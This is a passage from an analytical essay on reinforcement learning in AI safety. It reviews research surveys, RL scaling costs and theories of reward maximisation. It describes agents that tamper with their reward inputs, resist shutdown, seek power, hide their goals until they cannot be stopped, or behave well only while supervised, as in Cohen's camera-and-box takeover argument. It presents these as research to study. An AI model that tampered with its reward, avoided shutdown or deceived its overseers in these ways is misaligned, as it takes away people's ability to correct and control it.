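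RL is prominent in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's results. They mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts and found four clusters: safe RL, human and social concerns, supervised learning, and attacks with inputs designed to fool a model. Simulations of agents, which draw mostly on RL, are the second-largest group of methods.

Most of this RL research is about keeping a machine within set limits in an uncertain environment, which has little to do with the scenarios Loosemore attacked. Typical questions are whether a controller is stable and whether it satisfies its constraints. Loosemore accepted RL in limited roles like these. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by risk, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and unsafe exploration came fifth of eight. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", includes proofs about agents that modify themselves or bypass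 their reward signals.

The review leaves out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, which is a large gap for this question because the people Loosemore criticised did much of their writing there. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also did not count RL papers as a category, so their results don't show what percentage of papers were about RL. The search term "robust" brings in many papers about classifiers, which would lower any such percentage.

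In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They used titles and abstracts to put each paper in the best fitting of 11 categories, with a language model as a check.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
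| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety; controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Improving human feedback was the largest category in the three companies' published safety research, at 39 percent. RLHF is a key technique in this category, which also includes RL from AI feedback, in which one model judges another's output, and debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. The table has no separate category for RL, and the 39 percent doesn't measure RL research, because some papers in this category may not use RL and papers in other categories may use it.

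Commercial motives help explain this. Delaney and colleagues point out that RLHF began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies had a reason to work on it whatever they thought about future risks. Companies also keep some safety research private, or publish it in forms other than papers, and the review could not include that work.

### Language models and the return of RL

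In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell at Berkeley and later joined Google DeepMind, described how her concerns had changed. Watching AlphaGo win had persuaded her that machines were becoming very good at pursuing clear goals, and she worried about how to give them goals in settings where the goal was less clear. A self-driving car, for instance, sometimes ought to cross a double line even though the law forbids it. She also imagined telling a robot to clean a room containing an elaborate house of cards, and worried at the time that the robot would not know people wanted to keep it.

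Dragan said that Google's Gemini could tell you that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. She had come to worry instead that a model might understand what people want while its training optimises something else. She thought it seemed promising to ask the model what people want and use its answers as the goal, but models' answers still changed with the wording of a question.

Dragan had also once been reassured by the thought that RL was not good enough to produce a dangerous planner. She came to think it might not need to be. A model might learn to plan during pretraining, because planning helps it predict what people will do next, and RL would then only have to direct that ability towards some goal. She did not report observing this. If it can happen, Loosemore's argument that RL requires enormous resources gives little reassurance.

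By 2025, research labelled as RL was a small part of the field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts about 800 links to papers and posts by research agenda. "RL safety" has 11, or about 1.4 percent. Assistance games, which continue the work on cooperative inverse RL, have 5, and "mild optimisation", which aims to stop systems from pursuing a goal too hard, has 4. By comparison, sparse coding, a way of breaking a network's internal activity into recognisable features, has 44, and a group of studies that attack models to see how they fail has 57.

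These labels understate the role of RL. The review has 17 links about monitoring a model's chain of thought, and companies such as OpenAI use RL to teach models to produce one. Another 16 are about post-training, which often includes RL. The number of links is also a poor guide to effort, since the reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models' behaviour through training.

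The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also sorts agendas by the problem they address. It connects 24 agendas with the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 with the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. Neither problem is specific to RL.

Small differences in these numbers mean little. The reviewers are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They also left out misuse, policy and most work on restraining capabilities. One commenter found that three outputs in a section about their own organisation had invented titles but correct links.

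Researchers have nevertheless returned to RL to study reward hacking by language models. In 2025, METR published a report on o3 and Turner wrote a post about what such cheating proves. In 2026, Wang and colleagues surveyed reward hacking in large models, and Højmark and colleagues proposed a measure of reward-seeking. These works show renewed interest, but not what share of research it makes up. None of the three reviews covers 2026 or tracks the share of RL papers from year to year, and their samples differ too much to combine into a single trend. None includes a survey of whether researchers think the field's current work is on track. Counts of papers can't show this, because people may publish on a topic for its convenience or commercial value while doubting that it matters most.

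A few researchers assume that advanced AI will run on RL. The *Shallow review* lists 6 links for "brainlike-AGI safety", an agenda premised on a kind of RL that nobody has invented yet. But far more of the field's work now depends on neural networks, with about 200 of the review's 800 links concerning interpretability. Another agenda, with 7 links, is based on the worry that tools for reading and steering a network's internal activity will stop working if later AI runs on a different kind of computation. Loosemore objected to studying one design in the hope that the results transfer, and his objection applies at least as well to interpretability as to the work on RL.

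## How far reinforcement learning has scaled since 2016

Loosemore's case included three factual claims about reinforcement learning (RL), and ten years of results now bear on them. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* he wrote that work on RL since at least the 1960s had produced no system able to control meaningful behaviour in the real world, and that the computing power RL needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He also told Sotala that "RL stops working when the other stuff becomes clever", meaning the machinery around it.

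### From board games to software

In March 2016, seven months before the essay, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human players and then improved it with RL. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started from random play and went on to win all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and MuZero (2019) learned to play without being given the rules.

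Video games came next. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team game in which an agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions over a match of about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five needed the equivalent of some 45,000 years of practice, with small rewards during matches for things like collecting gold. It could only play Dota.

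Many people who worked with RL shared Loosemore's low opinion of it. Irpan (2018) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that when people asked whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70 percent of the time. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* blamed "pure RL", in which an agent starts with no prior knowledge, and argued for giving agents knowledge and instruction.

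In 2022, RL was mostly a way of making language models helpful and polite, since the models already had the knowledge they needed. OpenAI made InstructGPT that year by training its language model GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

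That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, which had learned through RL to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a similar model, DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied RL to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16 to 71 percent.

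RL then became an industry. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, was working mostly on RL. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed major capability gains to growth in RL compute.

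*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses reinforcement learning to train its coding model, Composer. To create a practice task, an agent takes a working program with a large set of tests and deletes one feature, leaving the rest functional. Composer has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward. Composer soon gets most of its training problems right, so Cursor selects and creates harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

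Loosemore's statement that RL had never controlled meaningful behaviour is therefore out of date. It is harder to say whether these systems are the kind he had in mind, which depends partly on how much of their training is RL.

### How much of the training is RL

Leading companies rarely publish the split between pretraining and RL, so the available figures come from a few disclosures and some educated guesses.

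| Model | Date | RL compute compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, largest version | 2022 | About 1.6 percent (OpenAI's figures) |
| o1 | 2024 | About 1 percent (a rough guess by Toby Ord) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5 percent, in chip-hours (DeepSeek's figures) |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 10 percent (a rough guess by Ord) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal, judging by a chart from its maker, xAI |
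| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100 percent, counting all post-training |

The last row comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). Cursor kept Composer 1's pretrained model and scaled RL up 20 times. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute went into additional training and RL, but "additional training" includes more next-token prediction, so RL's share is smaller. Cursor is also unusual because it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that gets its pretrained model from someone else will naturally spend its own money on the later stages. The K2 Team, which did its own pretraining, still used most of its compute on pretraining.

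RL's scale also looks smaller when measured in arithmetic rather than chip-hours. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in RL, because the model spends much of its time in RL generating text. At the midpoints, a chip does half as much arithmetic in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining, so DeepSeek-R1's 5 percent would shrink to about 2.5 percent.

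Despite these uncertainties, RL compute clearly grew relative to pretraining compute, from around a hundredth of it to roughly equal in some models within about three years.

### Does the cost explode?

Researchers have since measured how fast the resources needed for RL grow. The *'RL scaling' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists two relevant studies of agents that learn from scratch.

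In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex on boards of different sizes. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, which is the kind of exponential growth Loosemore described. Going from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 board therefore multiplied the compute needed by 7⁶, or nearly 118,000.

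In *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hilton and colleagues found a milder effect from delayed rewards, the difficulty Loosemore had stressed. In a toy task, making the agent look further ahead mostly multiplied the compute needed for training by some factor, and had little effect on how quickly performance improved with more compute.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known argument that RL scales badly for language models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, made little further progress that way, and switched to RL. In October 2025, Ord tried to work out how far RL could go.

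Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's AIME score against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute the model spends thinking about each problem. Both show compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. On the thinking chart, 100 times more compute raises the score from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. On the RL chart, 100 times more compute raises it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points for every tenfold increase. The same 60-point gain would therefore take 60 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases in RL compute, or a factor of about 4,300. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the thinking slope, which gives four tenfold increases and his figure of 10,000. A later curve for o3 roughly agrees, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute took the score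 from 26 to 88 percent.

Early increases in RL were still cheap because RL began as a small fraction of the total training cost. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of 9 percent. If RL costs as much as pretraining, ten times more raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is a 5.5-fold increase. Ord thought that the leading companies were close to this point and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap RL scaling.

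Ord also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match one full step in the GPT series, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which earlier research had found gave about the same improvement as 1,000 times more thinking. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, RL compute would have to grow by a factor of a million. For Grok 4, Ord wrote, this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in the data centre with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. This resembles Loosemore's claims about scale, but Ord showed his calculations.

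Ord also argued that RL's benefits come mainly from letting a model make good use of a longer chain of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. The developer pays for training once but for the longer chain of thought every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts this last point but disputes how much it matters. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to get 27 percent right in April 2025. In December, a later model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that such figures may overstate the ability of small models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

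Epoch AI also gives the 10,000-fold figure little weight. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. The slope can also change with the RL method. In a study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method improved at more than twice the rate of GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. If a better method doubled the slope on Ord's chart, the 60-point gain would take about 66 times as much compute, instead of 4,300 times. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings while RL was a small part of the cost.

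Another of Ord's assumptions, that pretraining had stalled, became outdated in 2026. In November OpenAI published a curve of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the curve as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, RL and longer thinking account for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, but not for all of its progress since.

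Loosemore was right that RL quickly becomes expensive. Its cost grows exponentially, because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. But the cost of pretraining also grows exponentially, and companies paid for several steps in the GPT series, each using about 100 times more compute than the last. Costs also depend on more than scale. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company credits better algorithms for this.

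### Is this global RL?

Researchers built capable RL systems without converting the universe into a computer, but they did not start from nothing. So people who agree on every figure above can still disagree about whether those figures refute Loosemore.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that pretraining loss is a poor basis for limits on AI development because it does not reflect what RL adds later. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives the numbers.

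| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores on the index differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than any of them but scored below o1 and o3. The differences were smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same prediction loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The comparison is imperfect because the index mixes different test settings and the reasoning models also spend longer on each question. But if the reward were one unimportant number among thousands, as Loosemore predicted, differences this large would be hard to explain.

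RL also affects more of a model's behaviour than he acknowledged. Kaplan says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. The training algorithm can adjust any of the network's weights to raise the reward, so RL can change more than a small local circuit.

On the other reading, the extra machinery is pretraining, and nearly all of a language model's abilities come from it. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher mentioned earlier as a critic of Silver and Sutton, took this view in 2025. A commenter on his work proposed instead that pretraining gives a model many potential behaviours and RL selects among them. Cursor's experience is consistent with both accounts. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a model's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL.

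Cursor also had to extend RL itself. One attempt at a programming task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, for instance, the final reward barely changes. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This is closer to teaching by example than to reward, although Cursor still uses a reward for the whole attempt.

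The second reading describes the systems better. Developers use many graders, one for each sort of task, and much of a language model's behaviour comes from text that people wrote, so no single reward controls everything the model does. Loosemore's prediction has held up so far in the strict sense of global RL.

But his conclusion does not follow from it. RL still worked when the rest of the system became more capable, and in Rush's result a better pretrained model also performed better after RL. A model can also game a reward without having learned everything from reward. For safety, how much freedom training leaves a model may matter more than whether it is called RL. A model rewarded for passing tests can pass them in any way that earns the reward, while imitating text constrains each word.

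### Agents that learn from experience

Some researchers expect AI to move closer to what Loosemore had in mind. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes the companies' current bet that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will acquire general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks. He sees an obstacle, which is that the training tasks must be easy to repeat many times. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in identical sandboxes, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to do a lot of work to build replicas of such websites. They now use RL on much longer tasks than Loosemore thought possible, but they still depend on clear rewards.

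In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton propose basing those rewards on measurements of the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption or heart rate. They predict that agents with such rewards will learn mostly from their own experience and gain superhuman abilities. They also mention an argument that pursuing even one such signal effectively enough might produce broad intelligence, because achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. Two of the field's leading figures therefore treat global RL as a serious possibility.

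They plan to control such agents by letting users shape the reward. Someone might ask for help with fitness, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then correct the reward over time, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

Byrnes also expects such agents, but argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan would fail. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. At present, when an agent misbehaves, developers switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent could behave well until nobody could stop it, and user feedback would not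 help while it hid its goals.

Byrnes makes this forecast only about machines that do not exist. He thinks today's language models are safer because they learn much of their behaviour from people by imitating text. An agent that learned mainly from reward would not acquire human behaviour in this way.

He expects those agents because he thinks the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, runs on a form of RL. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that a person can learn to drive in about a week, whereas companies have spent some 15 years and $5 billion on self-driving cars. A commenter replied that the person already has years of experience of the world, and that engineers have spent a century designing roads for human drivers. If so, much of the human advantage is a kind of pretraining, which weakens the case for returning to agents that learn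 mainly from reward.

The reward function is a very small part of a reinforcement learning program, but a great deal depends on it. Byrnes notes that changing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would make it an expert at losing board games instead of winning them. He estimates that a typical 300-page textbook spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on how to maximise it. The choice can be subtle. For example, a reward function meant to punish lying can only punish the lies that the program detects, so in practice it punishes the agent for getting caught. His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, suggests studying human social instincts, which he takes as proof that some reward functions produce creatures that care about others.

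Byrnes's complaint is the opposite of Loosemore's. He estimates that more than 90 percent of researchers working on the safety of advanced AI now focus on language models, and he calls his own work on RL agents "a bit of a lonely pursuit".

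## Theory on whether training with reward makes a system pursue reward

Developers now train AI with a great deal of reward, but that alone does not settle what the trained AI will pursue. Bostrom thought it did, writing in *Superintelligence* (2014) that RL methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He expected such a system to seize control of its reward as it became more intelligent, and concluded that RL looked unpromising as a way to build safe AI. As gjm pointed out, the book does not predict an AI made by RL alone, but this passage does make a claim about what RL would produce if used. Alex Turner quotes the passage in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calls it nonsense, and thinks he lost thousands of hours of his own work to the same mistake.

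### What an ideal reward maximiser would do

Several papers support Bostrom's expectation, provided that the machine does maximise reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to study what a perfect reward maximiser would do.

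Ring and Orseau gave their agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they arrive. An RL agent receives its reward as one of those inputs, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. The agent need not be certain that the box exists to choose this. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it would earn if the box existed but it didn't use it. The expected average reward is at least P if it tries to use the box, and at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, even assuming it would earn full reward in a world without the box. The agent will therefore try to use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, it will do so by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

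Other designs also used the box to control their own inputs. An agent whose goal depended on its observations would give itself the observations that satisfied the goal, and an agent built to predict its inputs would make them predictable. Only an agent that sought knowledge avoided constant use of the box, because it could learn nothing about the world from inputs it had written. Among these ideal agents, then, the problem comes from defining success by what the agent observes. RL does this, but other methods can too, which supports the defenders' view that such results transfer beyond RL.

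Ring and Orseau also considered environments that could rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best RL agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to keep its code intact, because the box would give it full reward for as long as that code ran.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They considered an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Such an agent may conclude that its goal is the reward itself, and no observation can disprove this.

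In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrated the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: that its reward equals the number on the box, and that its reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will learn to control what the camera sees. The best way to keep that control is to make sure nobody can ever interfere, which for a sufficiently capable agent means taking over the world.

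The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen described in the interview how most of them could fail.

| Assumption about the agent | When it would fail |
|---|---|
| It thinks up hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | The task is narrow enough to do well without such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when information is worth having | Somebody deliberately designs an agent that does not, as Cohen has done in theory |
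| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended | In chess, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates games |
| It can experiment cheaply | It cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward | The agent and the person rewarding it stay sealed in a room until the task is over |
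| It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible | Cohen thinks this clearly holds |

Careful design can remove even an ideal RL agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out design principles for doing this.

All these results describe what an agent would do if it chose its actions by how much reward it expected. They don't show whether training produces such an agent.

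### Turner's objection

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training with reward usually does not make a system pursue reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Someone who enjoys pizza gets reward in the brain from eating it, but is a reward optimizer only if they would reliably give up the pizza to get the reward some other way. Turner expected reward to matter somewhat to capable RL agents, as it does to some people, but not to be their main motive.

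Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm. Early in training the robot is probably not computing anything about the button, so the presses have no such computations to strengthen. If it later becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. A robot that wants rubbish in bins therefore has a reason not to press it. Turner thought people mostly avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. He also thought the word "reward" misleads because it suggests something any agent would enjoy, and he proposed "cognition-updater" instead.

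Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop these ideas, pointed out that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. This would be power-seeking without any desire for reward, and the trainer would still lose control of the button.

Turner also answered a common argument that if training keeps the agents that get the most reward, it must favour agents that want reward. He replied that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their goal. Training also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching the only red object in its environment, training selects for agents that seek red things just as strongly as for agents that want reward.

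Another argument is based on theorems that certain RL algorithms always end up with the best possible policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding situations to those that lead to them. If drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually send the agent there. But a real agent cannot explore every possibility, and one that tried every action would soon die. Turner accepted that AIXI would seize its reward, but he thought this had no practical relevance because he knew of no real training method that produces something like AIXI in the limit.

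### What one update does

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. These include REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, and PPO, a refinement from 2017. Developers use methods from this family to train language models.

Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a, let r(a) be the reward for that action, and let θ stand for the policy's weights. The average reward is

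J(θ) = Σ π(a) × r(a)

where Σ means adding up over all the actions. To increase J, the algorithm needs its gradient, written ∇J, which is the slope of J with respect to each weight. The slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

This is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the algorithm can estimate it from a single action. REINFORCE takes an action, observes the reward r, and changes the weights by the rule

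θ ← θ + α × r × ∇log π(a)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The learning rate α sets the overall size of the steps and the reward scales each one, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that step. PPO scales each step by the advantage instead, which is how much better the outcome was than expected, so an action that brings a positive but lower-than-expected reward becomes less likely.

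Suppose the robot has a single weight θ. It bins the rubbish with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the squashing function from the formula for human preferences, and otherwise presses its own reward button. Binning earns a reward of 1 and pressing earns 10. The slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability is 1 − p after binning and −p after pressing. Let θ = 0, so that each action has a probability of 50 percent, and let α = 1. The next update then depends on which action the robot happens to take.

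| What happens | Change in θ | New chance of binning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot bins rubbish and earns 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| The same, but binning earns 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| The robot presses the button and earns 10 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 0.7% |

The button's reward of 10 doesn't affect the first update. The robot has become less likely to press the button, even though pressing it gives ten times the reward, because the algorithm learns only from actions the robot has taken. If the initial chance of pressing were one in a million, the robot would have only about a 1 percent chance of pressing it even once in 10,000 training steps.

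A single press, however, would make the robot press the button more than 99 percent of the time. The two possible first steps, 0.5 and −5, are equally likely, so their average is −2.25, a move towards the button. Training moves towards higher reward on average when the policy tries the relevant actions. Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can understand how a press would affect it.

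A robot that has learned to press the button would count as a reward optimizer under Turner's definition, which is based only on choices. But the robot has no beliefs about reward, and it would keep pressing the button even if somebody disconnected it. It is therefore not true by definition that training with reward makes reward the policy's goal, and Bostrom's sentence is wrong as a general description of RL.

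A trained system could still pursue reward, because the update rule does not restrict how the network computes π(a). A large network might bin rubbish because it recognises rubbish, or because it predicts that binning will earn reward. Either way it earns the same reward, and the algorithm strengthens whichever computation produced the action. Which one the network learns depends on factors outside the formula, such as what it had already learned and which tasks it was trained on.

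A system might also pursue reward as a means to something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy with harmful goals that behaves well as long as it expects its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour earns high reward, so training strengthens the harmful goals that motivate it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* compares a system in training to a human captive whom aliens train to predict alien text by operating on the captive's brain after every mistake. The captive would not value a high score for its own sake, but might try to stop the surgery by copying the answers from a card that an instructor had left lying around. A commenter objected that the captive had goals before training began, whereas an untrained network has none.

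### The power-seeking theorems

In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote that researchers had lost "tens of thousands of researcher-hours" to mistakes like Bostrom's, because they spent years on problems built on wrong assumptions and then tried to adapt those problems to modern AI. He did not show how he arrived at the figure. At 2,000 hours a year, it equals about 10 to 50 years of one person's work. This is a serious loss for a small field, but far less than its total output.

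His own example was his work on power-seeking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to test mathematically Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that intelligent agents with very different goals would all seek power. They defined the power of a situation as the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. They measured this as the reward the best policy could get from that point on, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for how far ahead the agent looks.

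A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal three times out of four. The agent also has more power if it stays on, since the best of three random rewards averages 3/4, while a single one averages 1/2.

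The theorems do not depend on the rewards being random in this way. If a reward function makes being switched off the best outcome, swapping that outcome's reward with that of any of the other three makes staying on best. Each such function therefore has three rearrangements that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that symmetries of this kind make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions, and that these symmetries occur in many environments where someone can shut the agent down.

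These theorems are about optimal policies, and training may not produce one. In the robot example, the optimal policy always presses the button, but a robot that never tries the button won't learn to press it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and expected later work to extend the theory to learned policies.

Counting reward functions also gives little evidence about which policy training will find. Turner makes this point with an argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Almost all functions that correctly answer a set of practice sums give wrong answers to other sums, yet neural networks trained on addition do learn to add. Belrose and Pope were disputing the argument that training will probably produce AIs that scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Turner said that he had written two papers of irrelevant counting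 arguments himself.

The other paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its theorem requires only that changing some parameter can redirect the agent's choice. In one toy case, a rule picks option A if a number from 1 to 6 is 1, and option B otherwise. The rule does not maximise anything, but it picks B for five of the six numbers. The theorem does not apply to a rule that picks A for every number. It covers many more kinds of agent than the earlier result, but it still counts parameter settings without showing which ones training will reach.

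Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the theory to trained agents. They assumed that a trained agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The agent would have a reason to stay switched on even if its goal were to put rubbish in bins rather than to get reward. Turner's objection to treating reward as the goal therefore does not refute their result, though one can still doubt that training gives a system a stable goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results are more likely to predict future agents' behaviour if those agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

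Turner blamed the idea that RL produces reward maximisers for the hours he had misdirected. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he had given a different reason for writing the first paper. He had devised a method for avoiding side effects that penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals. It worked in small tests, and he wanted to know why preserving the ability to do random things also preserved the ability to do what people wanted. He also said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about making AI safe. The false idea may have made the theorems seem more important than they were, but it was not the only reason he worked on them.

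### Replies from planning and learning

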